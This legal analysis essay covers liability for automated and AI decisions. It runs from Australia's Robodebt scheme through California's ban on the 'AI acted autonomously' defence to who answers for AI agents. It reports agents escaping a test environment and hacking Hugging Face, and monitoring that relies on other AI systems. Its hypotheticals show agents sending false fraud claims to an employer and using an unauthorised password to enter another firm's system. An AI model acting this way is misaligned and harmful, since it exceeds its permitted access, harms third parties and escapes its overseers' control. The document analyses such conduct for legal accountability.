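Suppose a cook earned A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June and claimed no benefits, then was out of work from July to December and correctly claimed benefits for those 13 fortnights. The cook's annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system would therefore attribute A$1,000 of earnings to every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero. Unless the cook could produce evidence such as old payslips, the system would raise a debt even though the claim was correct.

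By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

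Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, took the Commonwealth to court. The government agreed to an order that averaged income alone could not establish a debt (barnoldlaw, 2022). In November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone. The following year it settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

Section 6A was in force throughout, but it could not make the scheme lawful by treating the calculations as the Secretary's own. A Secretary who had averaged the cook's income by hand would have had no better proof of a debt.

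### Who had decided, and who faced consequences

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the problem to choices people made before any notice went out. Officials in the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits system, proposed the scheme. Officials in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging would need new legislation. But the proposal that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, took to Cabinet in 2015 stated that none was required, and Cabinet approved it.

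The software then applied the rule to everyone. The Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules would stay in place until a human changed them (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

The Commission referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, its inspector found that a conflict of interest had tainted the refusal, Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports. The investigation began in April 2025, and its results came out in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* gives the findings on corruption. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports a separate taskforce's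 findings on workplace conduct.

| | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, public servant | Intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission | Serious corrupt conduct, but no referral to prosecutors |
| Serena Wilson, public servant | Intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, but no referral to prosecutors |
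| Kathryn Campbell, former head of Human Services | Breached the public service code 12 times, including by failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice | Cleared of corruption |
| Scott Morrison, former minister | Did not realise that the advice was misleading, because of failings in the departments | Cleared of corruption |

The other two referred officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, were also cleared of corruption. The taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached the code a total of 97 times.

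The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. In a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*, Morrison said that he had relied on his department's advice and that the advice was wrong.

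The findings against individuals are for misleading colleagues, misleading the Ombudsman and managing a department badly, not for raising the cook's debt. Public money paid for most of the redress, and the payments continue. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill on a later class action settlement (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government had promised that compensation for about 125,000 people would be tax-free, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

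### What the named office is worth

With a clause like section 6A, the cook has someone to appeal against from the first day and does not have to find out who wrote the software, whether a contractor ran it or which official approved it. The department has the power to cancel a wrongful debt and the money to repay it, and it remains answerable after the system's designers have left. This is a considerable advantage over Alabama's rule on driving software, which does not identify the offender.

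But the Secretary may know nothing about the cook. If the cook asks for reasons, somebody has to reconstruct them from the program's output, and nobody can say why the Secretary rejected the cook's explanation, because the Secretary never heard it. This matters a great deal when the official is supposed to judge whether repayment would be unfair, though it matters little when the question is whether a claimant has reached pension age.

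Robodebt exposed another weakness. An appeal normally concerns one decision, so the cook could get one debt cancelled while the same faulty rule produced thousands more that week. Many people who received a notice would have paid or given up. The most useful person to identify was whoever had approved averaging and vouched for its legality.

A better clause would keep the department as the party to sue and require a named senior official to approve each calculation rule, with the legal advice attached. The official would need the power to suspend the program. Otherwise the clause would only put the blame on a junior employee who did not control the system.

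### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department received more than 40 submissions in a public consultation, according to its page *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework.

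Some smaller changes have come first. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision under an Act. From December 10, 2026, privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). When Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

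Meanwhile, automation has spread. In November 2025 the government made a new assessment tool mandatory in aged care. Human assessors collected the information, but the tool assigned each person a level of support, and the assessors could not override it. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review, some from people whose health had worsened but whom the tool had placed at a lower level. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support professional judgement instead of replacing it.

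Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) calls the government's later fix too narrow because it allows an override only in "clearly incorrect" cases. Chaney, an independent, introduced her bill on September 7. It would require human oversight and a power to override high-risk decisions across the federal government, along with a fast right of review. It would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). A private member's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

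The government's own bill on disability support takes the opposite approach. As introduced, it would let computer systems make an "evaluative determination", which its explanatory memorandum defines to include exercising a discretion or forming a state of mind. The bill would thus provide by statute the mental process that the majority could not find in Pintarich's case. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that automated decisions would become harder to review. Parliament passed the bill in August 2026 (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026).

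The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate significant decisions in more circumstances, but keeps the right to human intervention from earlier data protection law. An organisation that makes such a decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell them, let them contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A computer can still decide a benefit claim alone under section 2, but the claimant can then ask for a person to review the decision.

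In a case like Pintarich's, a human reviewer might well have caught the mistake before the bank lent any money, but only by reading the letter before it went out. In the cook's case, a reviewer would have helped only if they could question the averaging rule. A reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have divided A$26,000 by 26 and confirmed the debt.

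## The defence that the software acted on its own

A clause like Australia's section 6A stops a department from blaming its computer for a wrongful debt, but most private firms that use AI are not subject to one. When an AI agent causes harm nobody asked for, the firm behind it may argue that the software acted on its own and that no person is responsible.

Suppose a dental clinic in California uses an AI agent to collect unpaid bills. A patient owes $600. The agent looks up her employer and emails her manager, falsely claiming that she is under investigation for fraud. The employer suspends her for a month, which costs her $4,000 in pay. Nobody at the clinic told the agent to contact employers or imagined that it would.

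### The argument, step by step

The clinic could put its defence like this:

1. The agent chose to send the email.
2. Nobody instructed it to do so.
3. Nobody could have foreseen that it would.
4. So no person is responsible for the patient's loss.

The defence assumes that people answer only for what they chose, ordered or could have foreseen, but the law has never limited responsibility in that way. An employer is liable when its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if it chose the driver carefully and told them to slow down.

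Legal answers to the defence target different parts of it:

| Legal answer | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Software is a tool, or part of the firm's own operations | That the agent's choice was separate from the clinic's conduct |
| Attribution rules, such as article 7 of the UN Model Law | That an act is the clinic's only if someone there ordered it |
| Negligence | That nobody could have foreseen the email |
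| Liability without fault, as in the UK's insurance scheme for automated vehicles | That somebody must have been careless |
| California's Assembly Bill 316 | That the clinic may use the agent's autonomy as a defence |
| Legal personhood for software | That there is nobody to hold responsible |

Personhood is the odd one out, because it accepts everything the clinic says about the agent and then makes the agent pay.

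### What Air Canada argued

The usual example of the defence is a small claim from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that nobody could apply after travelling.

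Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied within the 90 days. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon.

Rivers (2024), writing for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more trustworthy than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88, because the tribunal made two C$10 addition errors, both against Moffatt.

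In the decision, "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's description of where Air Canada's argument about its chatbot led, although later accounts often attribute the phrase to the airline. Rivers records the airline as arguing that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and adds that it never explained why. The phrase appears in his next sentence, which begins "In effect, Air Canada suggests".

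The airline's argument in the decision is broader and weaker than the autonomy defence. It did not depend on the chatbot having chosen anything, and it would also have freed the airline from answering for its human call-centre staff. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so it isn't clear that the software was AI in the current sense.

The error reached the California legislature, whose members were therefore acting against a defence whose best-known use may never have happened. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the case as an attempt at the defence and reproduces a BBC article in which the airline itself "said" the words. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the tribunal's paragraph in full, but still introduces it as the airline's attempted argument.

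Rivers replied that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website". The comparison suits software that answers questions about its owner's prices. The clinic's agent is less like a web page, because it searched for the employer and wrote to a stranger. A court could still hold the clinic responsible, but it would need a rule about attribution or negligence as well as the comparison with a website.

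Sookman (2024) treats the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a small step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the decision does not bind American courts and arose from a straightforward consumer dispute. The decision also leaves open whether a careful airline would be liable, because Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. An airline with good testing records might have defeated the negligence claim.

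### California's ban on the defence

Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, and the section took effect on January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the patient sues, the ban covers the clinic, the company that trained the model and any firm that adapted it for debt collection. The definition of AI is wide enough to include chatbots and driving software.

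The legislature was worried about a doctrine called intervening cause. Under this doctrine, a shop that carelessly leaves a box of knives unlocked may escape liability if a stranger takes one and stabs somebody, provided that nobody could have expected the crime. A firm might try to argue that its AI is like the stranger. Where a legislature has adopted the UN Model Law, Article 10 already rules out a similar excuse, that an automated system did it.

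The legislature's analysts had found no case in which the defence succeeded. The Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged this, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the defence theoretical, apparently unused in California and unlikely to work. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) is less consistent. It states in one passage that courts consider case by case whether AI autonomy is an independent cause, and in another that nobody has ever tested the defence in court.

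Supporters of the bill wanted to act before anyone raised this defence. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, pointed out that courts took 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

TechNet, which represents technology executives, argued that the bill risked creating strict liability, meaning liability without fault, by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later jointly made the narrower argument that a judge might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that the bill limited defendants' arguments before anyone had worked out when plaintiffs could sue.

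The strict liability objection was weak, because the patient still has to prove every element of her claim. The evidence objection was stronger, but an amendment of September 2, 2025 largely addressed it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still lists TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce as opponents on that date, though they may not have had time to reconsider.

The amendment preserves every other affirmative defence, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The clinic could therefore still argue that:

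- the employer was going to suspend the patient anyway, for an unrelated reason;
- no reasonable clinic would have expected a billing agent to write to an employer;
- the developer had removed a safeguard, or the manager was careless to act on an unverified email.

The second of these arguments, that nobody could have foreseen what the software did, is very close to the one the statute bans. The clinic may not argue that the agent sent the email on its own, but it may argue that the agent had never done anything like this in testing and that nobody could have predicted it. The Assembly's final analysis still described the bill as meant to rule out arguments that an AI acted unforeseeably, although the amended text expressly lets defendants present evidence of that. A judge should follow the text, and will probably have to tell the jury that the clinic is not excused because the agent acted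 on its own, but may be excused if nobody could have predicted what it did.

### Does the ban change who wins?

In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The best-known lawsuit of this kind shows that a defendant has little need for the argument the bill bans.

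Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to Raine's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

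These arguments are about causation, foreseeability and someone else's fault. OpenAI made them a few weeks before section 1714.46 took effect, but it could still make all of them under the section. None requires the company to say that ChatGPT acted autonomously. That claim would be awkward for OpenAI because it would invite a jury to ask why the company had released a product it could not control.

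OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. The California Assembly's analysts had found the same pattern among AI defendants, who were relying on free speech, on the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, and on gaps in the plaintiff's case.

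How a court classifies the software may affect plaintiffs more than the ban does. In a case against Character Technologies, a court treated the company's chatbot as a product, which lets plaintiffs argue that its design was defective, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains. Li (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, describes a case in China's Hangzhou Internet Court in which an AI system generated details of a university campus that did not exist, repeated the claim when the user objected, and produced a promise to compensate him. The court classed the output as a service rather than a product, and the user lost. Without product liability, a claimant usually has to prove that somebody was careless.

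The ban could still change the result when a jury divides fault. The California Assembly's analysts imagine a company that skips tests on its navigation software, after which a car accelerates into a closed road and injures a pedestrian. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If those damages came to $200,000 and jurors could put 40% of the fault on the software, the pedestrian would lose $80,000, because software cannot pay its share. Section 1714.46 still allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", but that phrase does not currently cover software.

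A judge might well have refused to let jurors blame a program even without the statute. The ban is still useful because it could prevent a bad precedent, but it mostly rules out a phrase that well-advised defendants were already avoiding. No court appears to have applied it yet.

### When plaintiffs plead autonomy

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. The break-in is an especially good real example of an act that nobody instructed.

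California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

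If that figure is right, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another escape. It might argue instead that its precautions were normal for the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But a court can find a practice careless even if the whole industry follows it.

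Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) stresses that agents attacked outside systems "without human control", and alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control the agents. The plaintiffs thus use the software's autonomy as an accusation against the developers. The more often agents act on their own, the harder it is for a developer to claim surprise, though a dental clinic that has never heard of such an incident can do so much more plausibly.

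### From acting party to legal person

A rule can treat software as having acted without making it a legal person. "The agent sent the email" describes an act, whereas "the agent owes the patient $4,000" makes sense only if the agent can owe debts. Even then, the debt helps the patient only if the agent has money.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. This was the last item on a list of options that included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and limited liability for firms that paid into a fund. The Commission never proposed creating such a status. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal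 personality.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave the best-known warning in 2017, arguing that people could use an electronic person as a liability shield by shifting onto it risks they would otherwise bear. If the clinic's agent were a legal person with $1,000 in its account, the patient might win her case against it and still be $3,000 short. The clinic would have kept the benefit of cheap debt collection and passed most of the cost of its mistakes to her.

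The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that traded tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985 and left huge debts. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the Council's creditors could not sue the member governments, because the Council was a separate legal person. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, similarly warns about firms that profit from AI and then avoid liability for it.

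Some American states have banned AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals and features of the environment, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law, as Mixon describes it, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and much else. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged the Utah law, arguing that a legislature cannot tell courts in advance what they may ever recognise. A 2025 Ohio bill, House Bill 469, would also make an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it does.

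Without that addition, a ban would stop the clinic from telling the patient to sue the agent, but would not establish whom she could sue instead. It also might not stop someone from setting up a company with $1,000 and letting software run it. The company would already be a legal person, so a court would have to consider whether its owners had abused the corporate form.

### A person with money behind it

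The case for limited personhood is much stronger when the law requires assets or insurance. For example, a law could require anyone who runs a debt-collection agent to register it and back it with $1 million of cover. The agent would be the defendant, and its fund would pay whenever it did something that would have been wrongful if a human had done it. The clinic and the developer would remain liable for their own carelessness.

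The patient would have to prove only what the email said and what it cost her. The clinic could not defeat her claim by arguing that the email was unforeseeable, an argument that California leaves open. She would not have to find out which of several firms had made the mistake, and she could still be paid if the clinic had closed. An insurer covering thousands of agents could see which ones led to claims and charge more for them, or require them to write only to approved addresses. The Roman *peculium* worked in a similar way.

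Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, give another argument for granting AI systems some legal rights. They say an AI system that could own property and make enforceable contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people even if its goals differed from theirs. This would answer the objection that software does not fear penalties, but only for a system that pursues long-term goals and has a use for money, and the clinic's billing agent may not be such a system.

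Nearly all the benefit to the patient comes from the money, not from making the agent a legal person. The UK already requires insurers to pay victims of automated vehicles without making the vehicles legal persons, and a legislature could require the same for billing agents. Personhood would also create a temptation to cap what everyone else owes. Once there is an agent to sue, firms will ask why they should be liable beyond its fund, and the European Parliament's list already included a version of that limit.

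Insurers may all refuse to cover the largest risks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its share offering, that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

Legal personhood has its clearest advantage over insurance when a software agent keeps running after its owner has vanished, perhaps paying for its computing from an online account. A court that could treat the agent as a defendant could seize the account, but courts can already seize property whose owner is missing, as they do with ships. If the account were empty, a fund like those that compensate victims of uninsured drivers would help anyone the agent had harmed more than a judgment against it would.

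## Users, deployers and developers: who answers for an AI agent

AI agents with no owner left to sue are still rare. Usually several people and firms have contributed to what an agent did, and each can blame another.

Suppose a furniture shop's bookkeeper tells an AI agent to finish the month's accounts by Friday. The shop rents the agent from a bookkeeping service, which runs it on a model that a large AI company trained. Some invoices from a trucking company are missing, so the agent starts a second agent to find them. The second agent logs in to the trucking company's computer system with an employee's password that nobody gave it. It finds the invoices but scrambles the delivery schedule, and the trucking company loses $200,000 because its trucks stand idle for two days.

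### Three candidates and a second agent

The shop is the user, because its bookkeeper set the task and the deadline. The bookkeeping service is the deployer. It decided which systems the agent could reach and which steps needed a human's approval. The AI company is the developer. It chose what to train the model not to do and how thoroughly to test it. Each could have prevented the loss in a different way.

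The second agent adds nobody who can pay, but it makes the bookkeeper's responsibility harder to judge, because she may never have known it existed. Mukherjee and Chang point out that sub-agents in many commercial tools act without asking the user to approve each step. In those tools, the user's ignorance results from the design.

The roles also overlap. An AI company that sells an agent directly to the public is both developer and deployer. Sometimes nobody has knowingly taken on a role. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) observe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents that their employers never approved. If the bookkeeper had signed up for the service with her own credit card, the shop's owner could not have set limits on an agent he had never heard of. Blycha and colleagues think company directors should answer for such use anyway, because directors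 have a duty to stay informed about serious risks.

Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists usually consider only an agent and the person whose goals it serves. This leaves out the outsiders the agent deals with, and often the deployer too. In one of their examples, a real shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The user had a contract with the agent's provider and could complain, but an outsider such as a trucking company has no contract with the service or the developer and never chose to deal with an AI agent.

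### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, and control requires knowing how the machine will behave.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its rules, and the operator can learn them from the manual. One of the two is therefore responsible when it causes harm.
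3. A learning machine acquires its rules from experience. In a phrase that Mukherjee and Chang quote, its maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour".
4. So neither the maker nor the operator has the control that responsibility requires.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
6. Society must therefore stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas cannot close.

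Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning while in use, but the third step also broadly holds for agents whose models stay fixed between releases. No one at the AI company could have predicted that an agent would use this password to enter this trucking company's system.

The weak point is the first step, which requires control over each act. The bookkeeping service decided to let an agent work overnight, gave it access to the internet and could have switched it off. The law regularly holds people liable for earlier decisions of this kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that Blycha and colleagues cite, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Britain's highest court held the Post Office responsible because burns from a lamp were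 foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

Blycha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents. Developers and others have published reports of agents exceeding their instructions, so a deployer ought to know that its own agent might do the same. On this view, an agent's unpredictability does not excuse the deployer, because it is one of the risks the deployer accepts.

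This answers Matthias's conclusion about legal liability better than his conclusion about moral blame. If the bookkeeping service took every precaution a careful firm would, making it pay $200,000 does not show that anyone there behaved badly. That seems tolerable in a damages claim, since the trucking company needs the money more than it needs someone to blame.

Matthias's argument also assumes that there are too few parties who could be held responsible, but the trucking company is just as likely to face too many, with each firm arguing that another should have prevented the break-in. Two recent American cases show how courts choose between a software company and its customers.

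### The vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination instead of suing the employers one by one. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

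Federal job discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, but rejected the theory that it was an employment agency. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools rejected some applicants and recommended others, work that an employer's own staff used to do. If so, the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. A company whose software only applied the employer's criteria would have a stronger argument that it was not an agent.

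The agent in this ruling is Workday, and the software is only the tool it used. A company can agree to act for somebody else, owe duties and pay damages. Treating Workday as the agent therefore avoids the usual difficulty with applying agency law to AI, which is that no legal person fills the agent's role. Blycha and colleagues list the ruling among authorities on a deployer's responsibility for automated conduct. More unusually, it lets a claimant go beyond the employers that deployed the software and sue its vendor.

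In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action open to other rejected applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that its tools had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In July she extended the collective to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. In these rulings the court decided who can sue and on what theory, but not whether the software discriminated.

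The trucking company could not use this theory directly, because Mobley relies on statutes that expressly extend an employer's duties to its agents, and no such statute covers a bookkeeping service that damages a stranger's computer system. The reasoning is still useful to the company, because a court that looks at the job a firm has taken over will give less weight to the firm's description of itself as a software supplier.

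### Who visited Amazon?

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, has so far had the opposite result. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

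Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant in November 2025. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*

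The appeal turned on how the assistant works:

1. A shopper asks it to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser on the shopper's own computer requests the page and displays it.
3. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
5. The shopper's browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, therefore held that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon's computers and lifted the ban. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Californian claim failed for the same reason. The statute also creates crimes, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The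 judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

The assistant's status as a tool matters less to this reasoning than it seems to. It rules out the assistant, which Amazon had not sued. The shopper and Perplexity are both legal persons, and the court could choose between them only because of the route the data took. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Perplexity compared its product to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The court did not decide which comparison was better.

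The result is defensible. If an adviser told a shopper over the phone where to click, most people would say that the shopper had visited the website. But the adviser might still have to answer for bad advice, and the court declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes two further difficulties. An AI company that helps its users too actively may become the one who legally acts, but the court did not identify when that happens. He adds that if Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, its users did, so Amazon might have claims against them. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

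Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling rests on what those servers did, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it.

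The trucking company's case differs in its favor if the bookkeeping service runs the agent on its own computers, because those computers contacted the trucking company's system directly. Ropes & Gray suggest that this design might lead to a different result. But the statute also requires intentional access, and nobody at the shop, the service or the AI company meant to enter the system. The anti-hacking claim could therefore fail against all three, even though a human employee who knowingly logged in with somebody else's password would be easy to hold liable.

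### What terms of service can and cannot do

Providers try to settle these questions in advance by contract. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers of shopping agents can disclaim responsibility for transactions between their users and merchants. They also limit what they owe the user. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the user's last twelve months of fees, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms set the cap at the greater of $100 or six months of fees. Where the cap was enforceable, a customer who had paid either company $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

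Businesses normally sign different contracts, but a cap like this could leave the furniture shop with most of the loss. If a court ordered the shop to pay the trucking company $200,000 and the bookkeeping service's terms limited its refund to $240, the shop would bear the remaining $199,760.

The trucking company never accepted any of these terms, so they do not limit what it can claim. A disclaimer only shifts the loss among the firms that agreed to it. It may fail even between those firms, because courts might refuse to enforce a term that makes the user responsible for everything, as the Future of Privacy Forum warns.

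Agents also accept terms on their users' behalf. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) describes a household agent that buys a suitable replacement product from a seller whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. Courts usually enforce online terms because the customer had a chance to read them. Patel argues that this reason is much weaker when the customer never saw the checkout page, though courts will still hesitate to reject standard terms altogether.

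Websites use their own terms against agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. In the version of the message that Constantin quotes, Amazon told customers who had sent Muse shopping that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that they had agreed to those conditions. This puts the customer in breach, although Meta built the assistant and, according to Amazon, had refused to remove Amazon from it. The provider's disclaimers and the Perplexity ruling also push responsibility towards the user, who usually has the least control over how the agent behaves.

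### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose Operational Agency to shift responsibility back towards the firms that design and run AI systems. They start with a user who asks an agent (CreatorBot) for a market report and gets one based on copyrighted work that its helper agents (ScraperBots) copied. Existing copyright law seems to hold nobody liable. The bots are not legal persons. The user copied nothing, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

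Under Operational Agency, a court would examine the software for evidence about the people who shaped it. Three features of the software stand in for the elements of legal fault:

| Element of fault | What the court examines | What it might find in CreatorBot |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Goal-directedness: what the system's makers built it to pursue | The developer rewarded speed and volume of data, and gave legal checks a lower priority |
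| Foresight | Predictive processing: the risks that the system could identify | Internal tests and the agent's own logs warned of probable infringement |
| Care | Safety architecture: the safeguards and the alternatives to them | The developer used a simple list of banned sites although a better filter was available |

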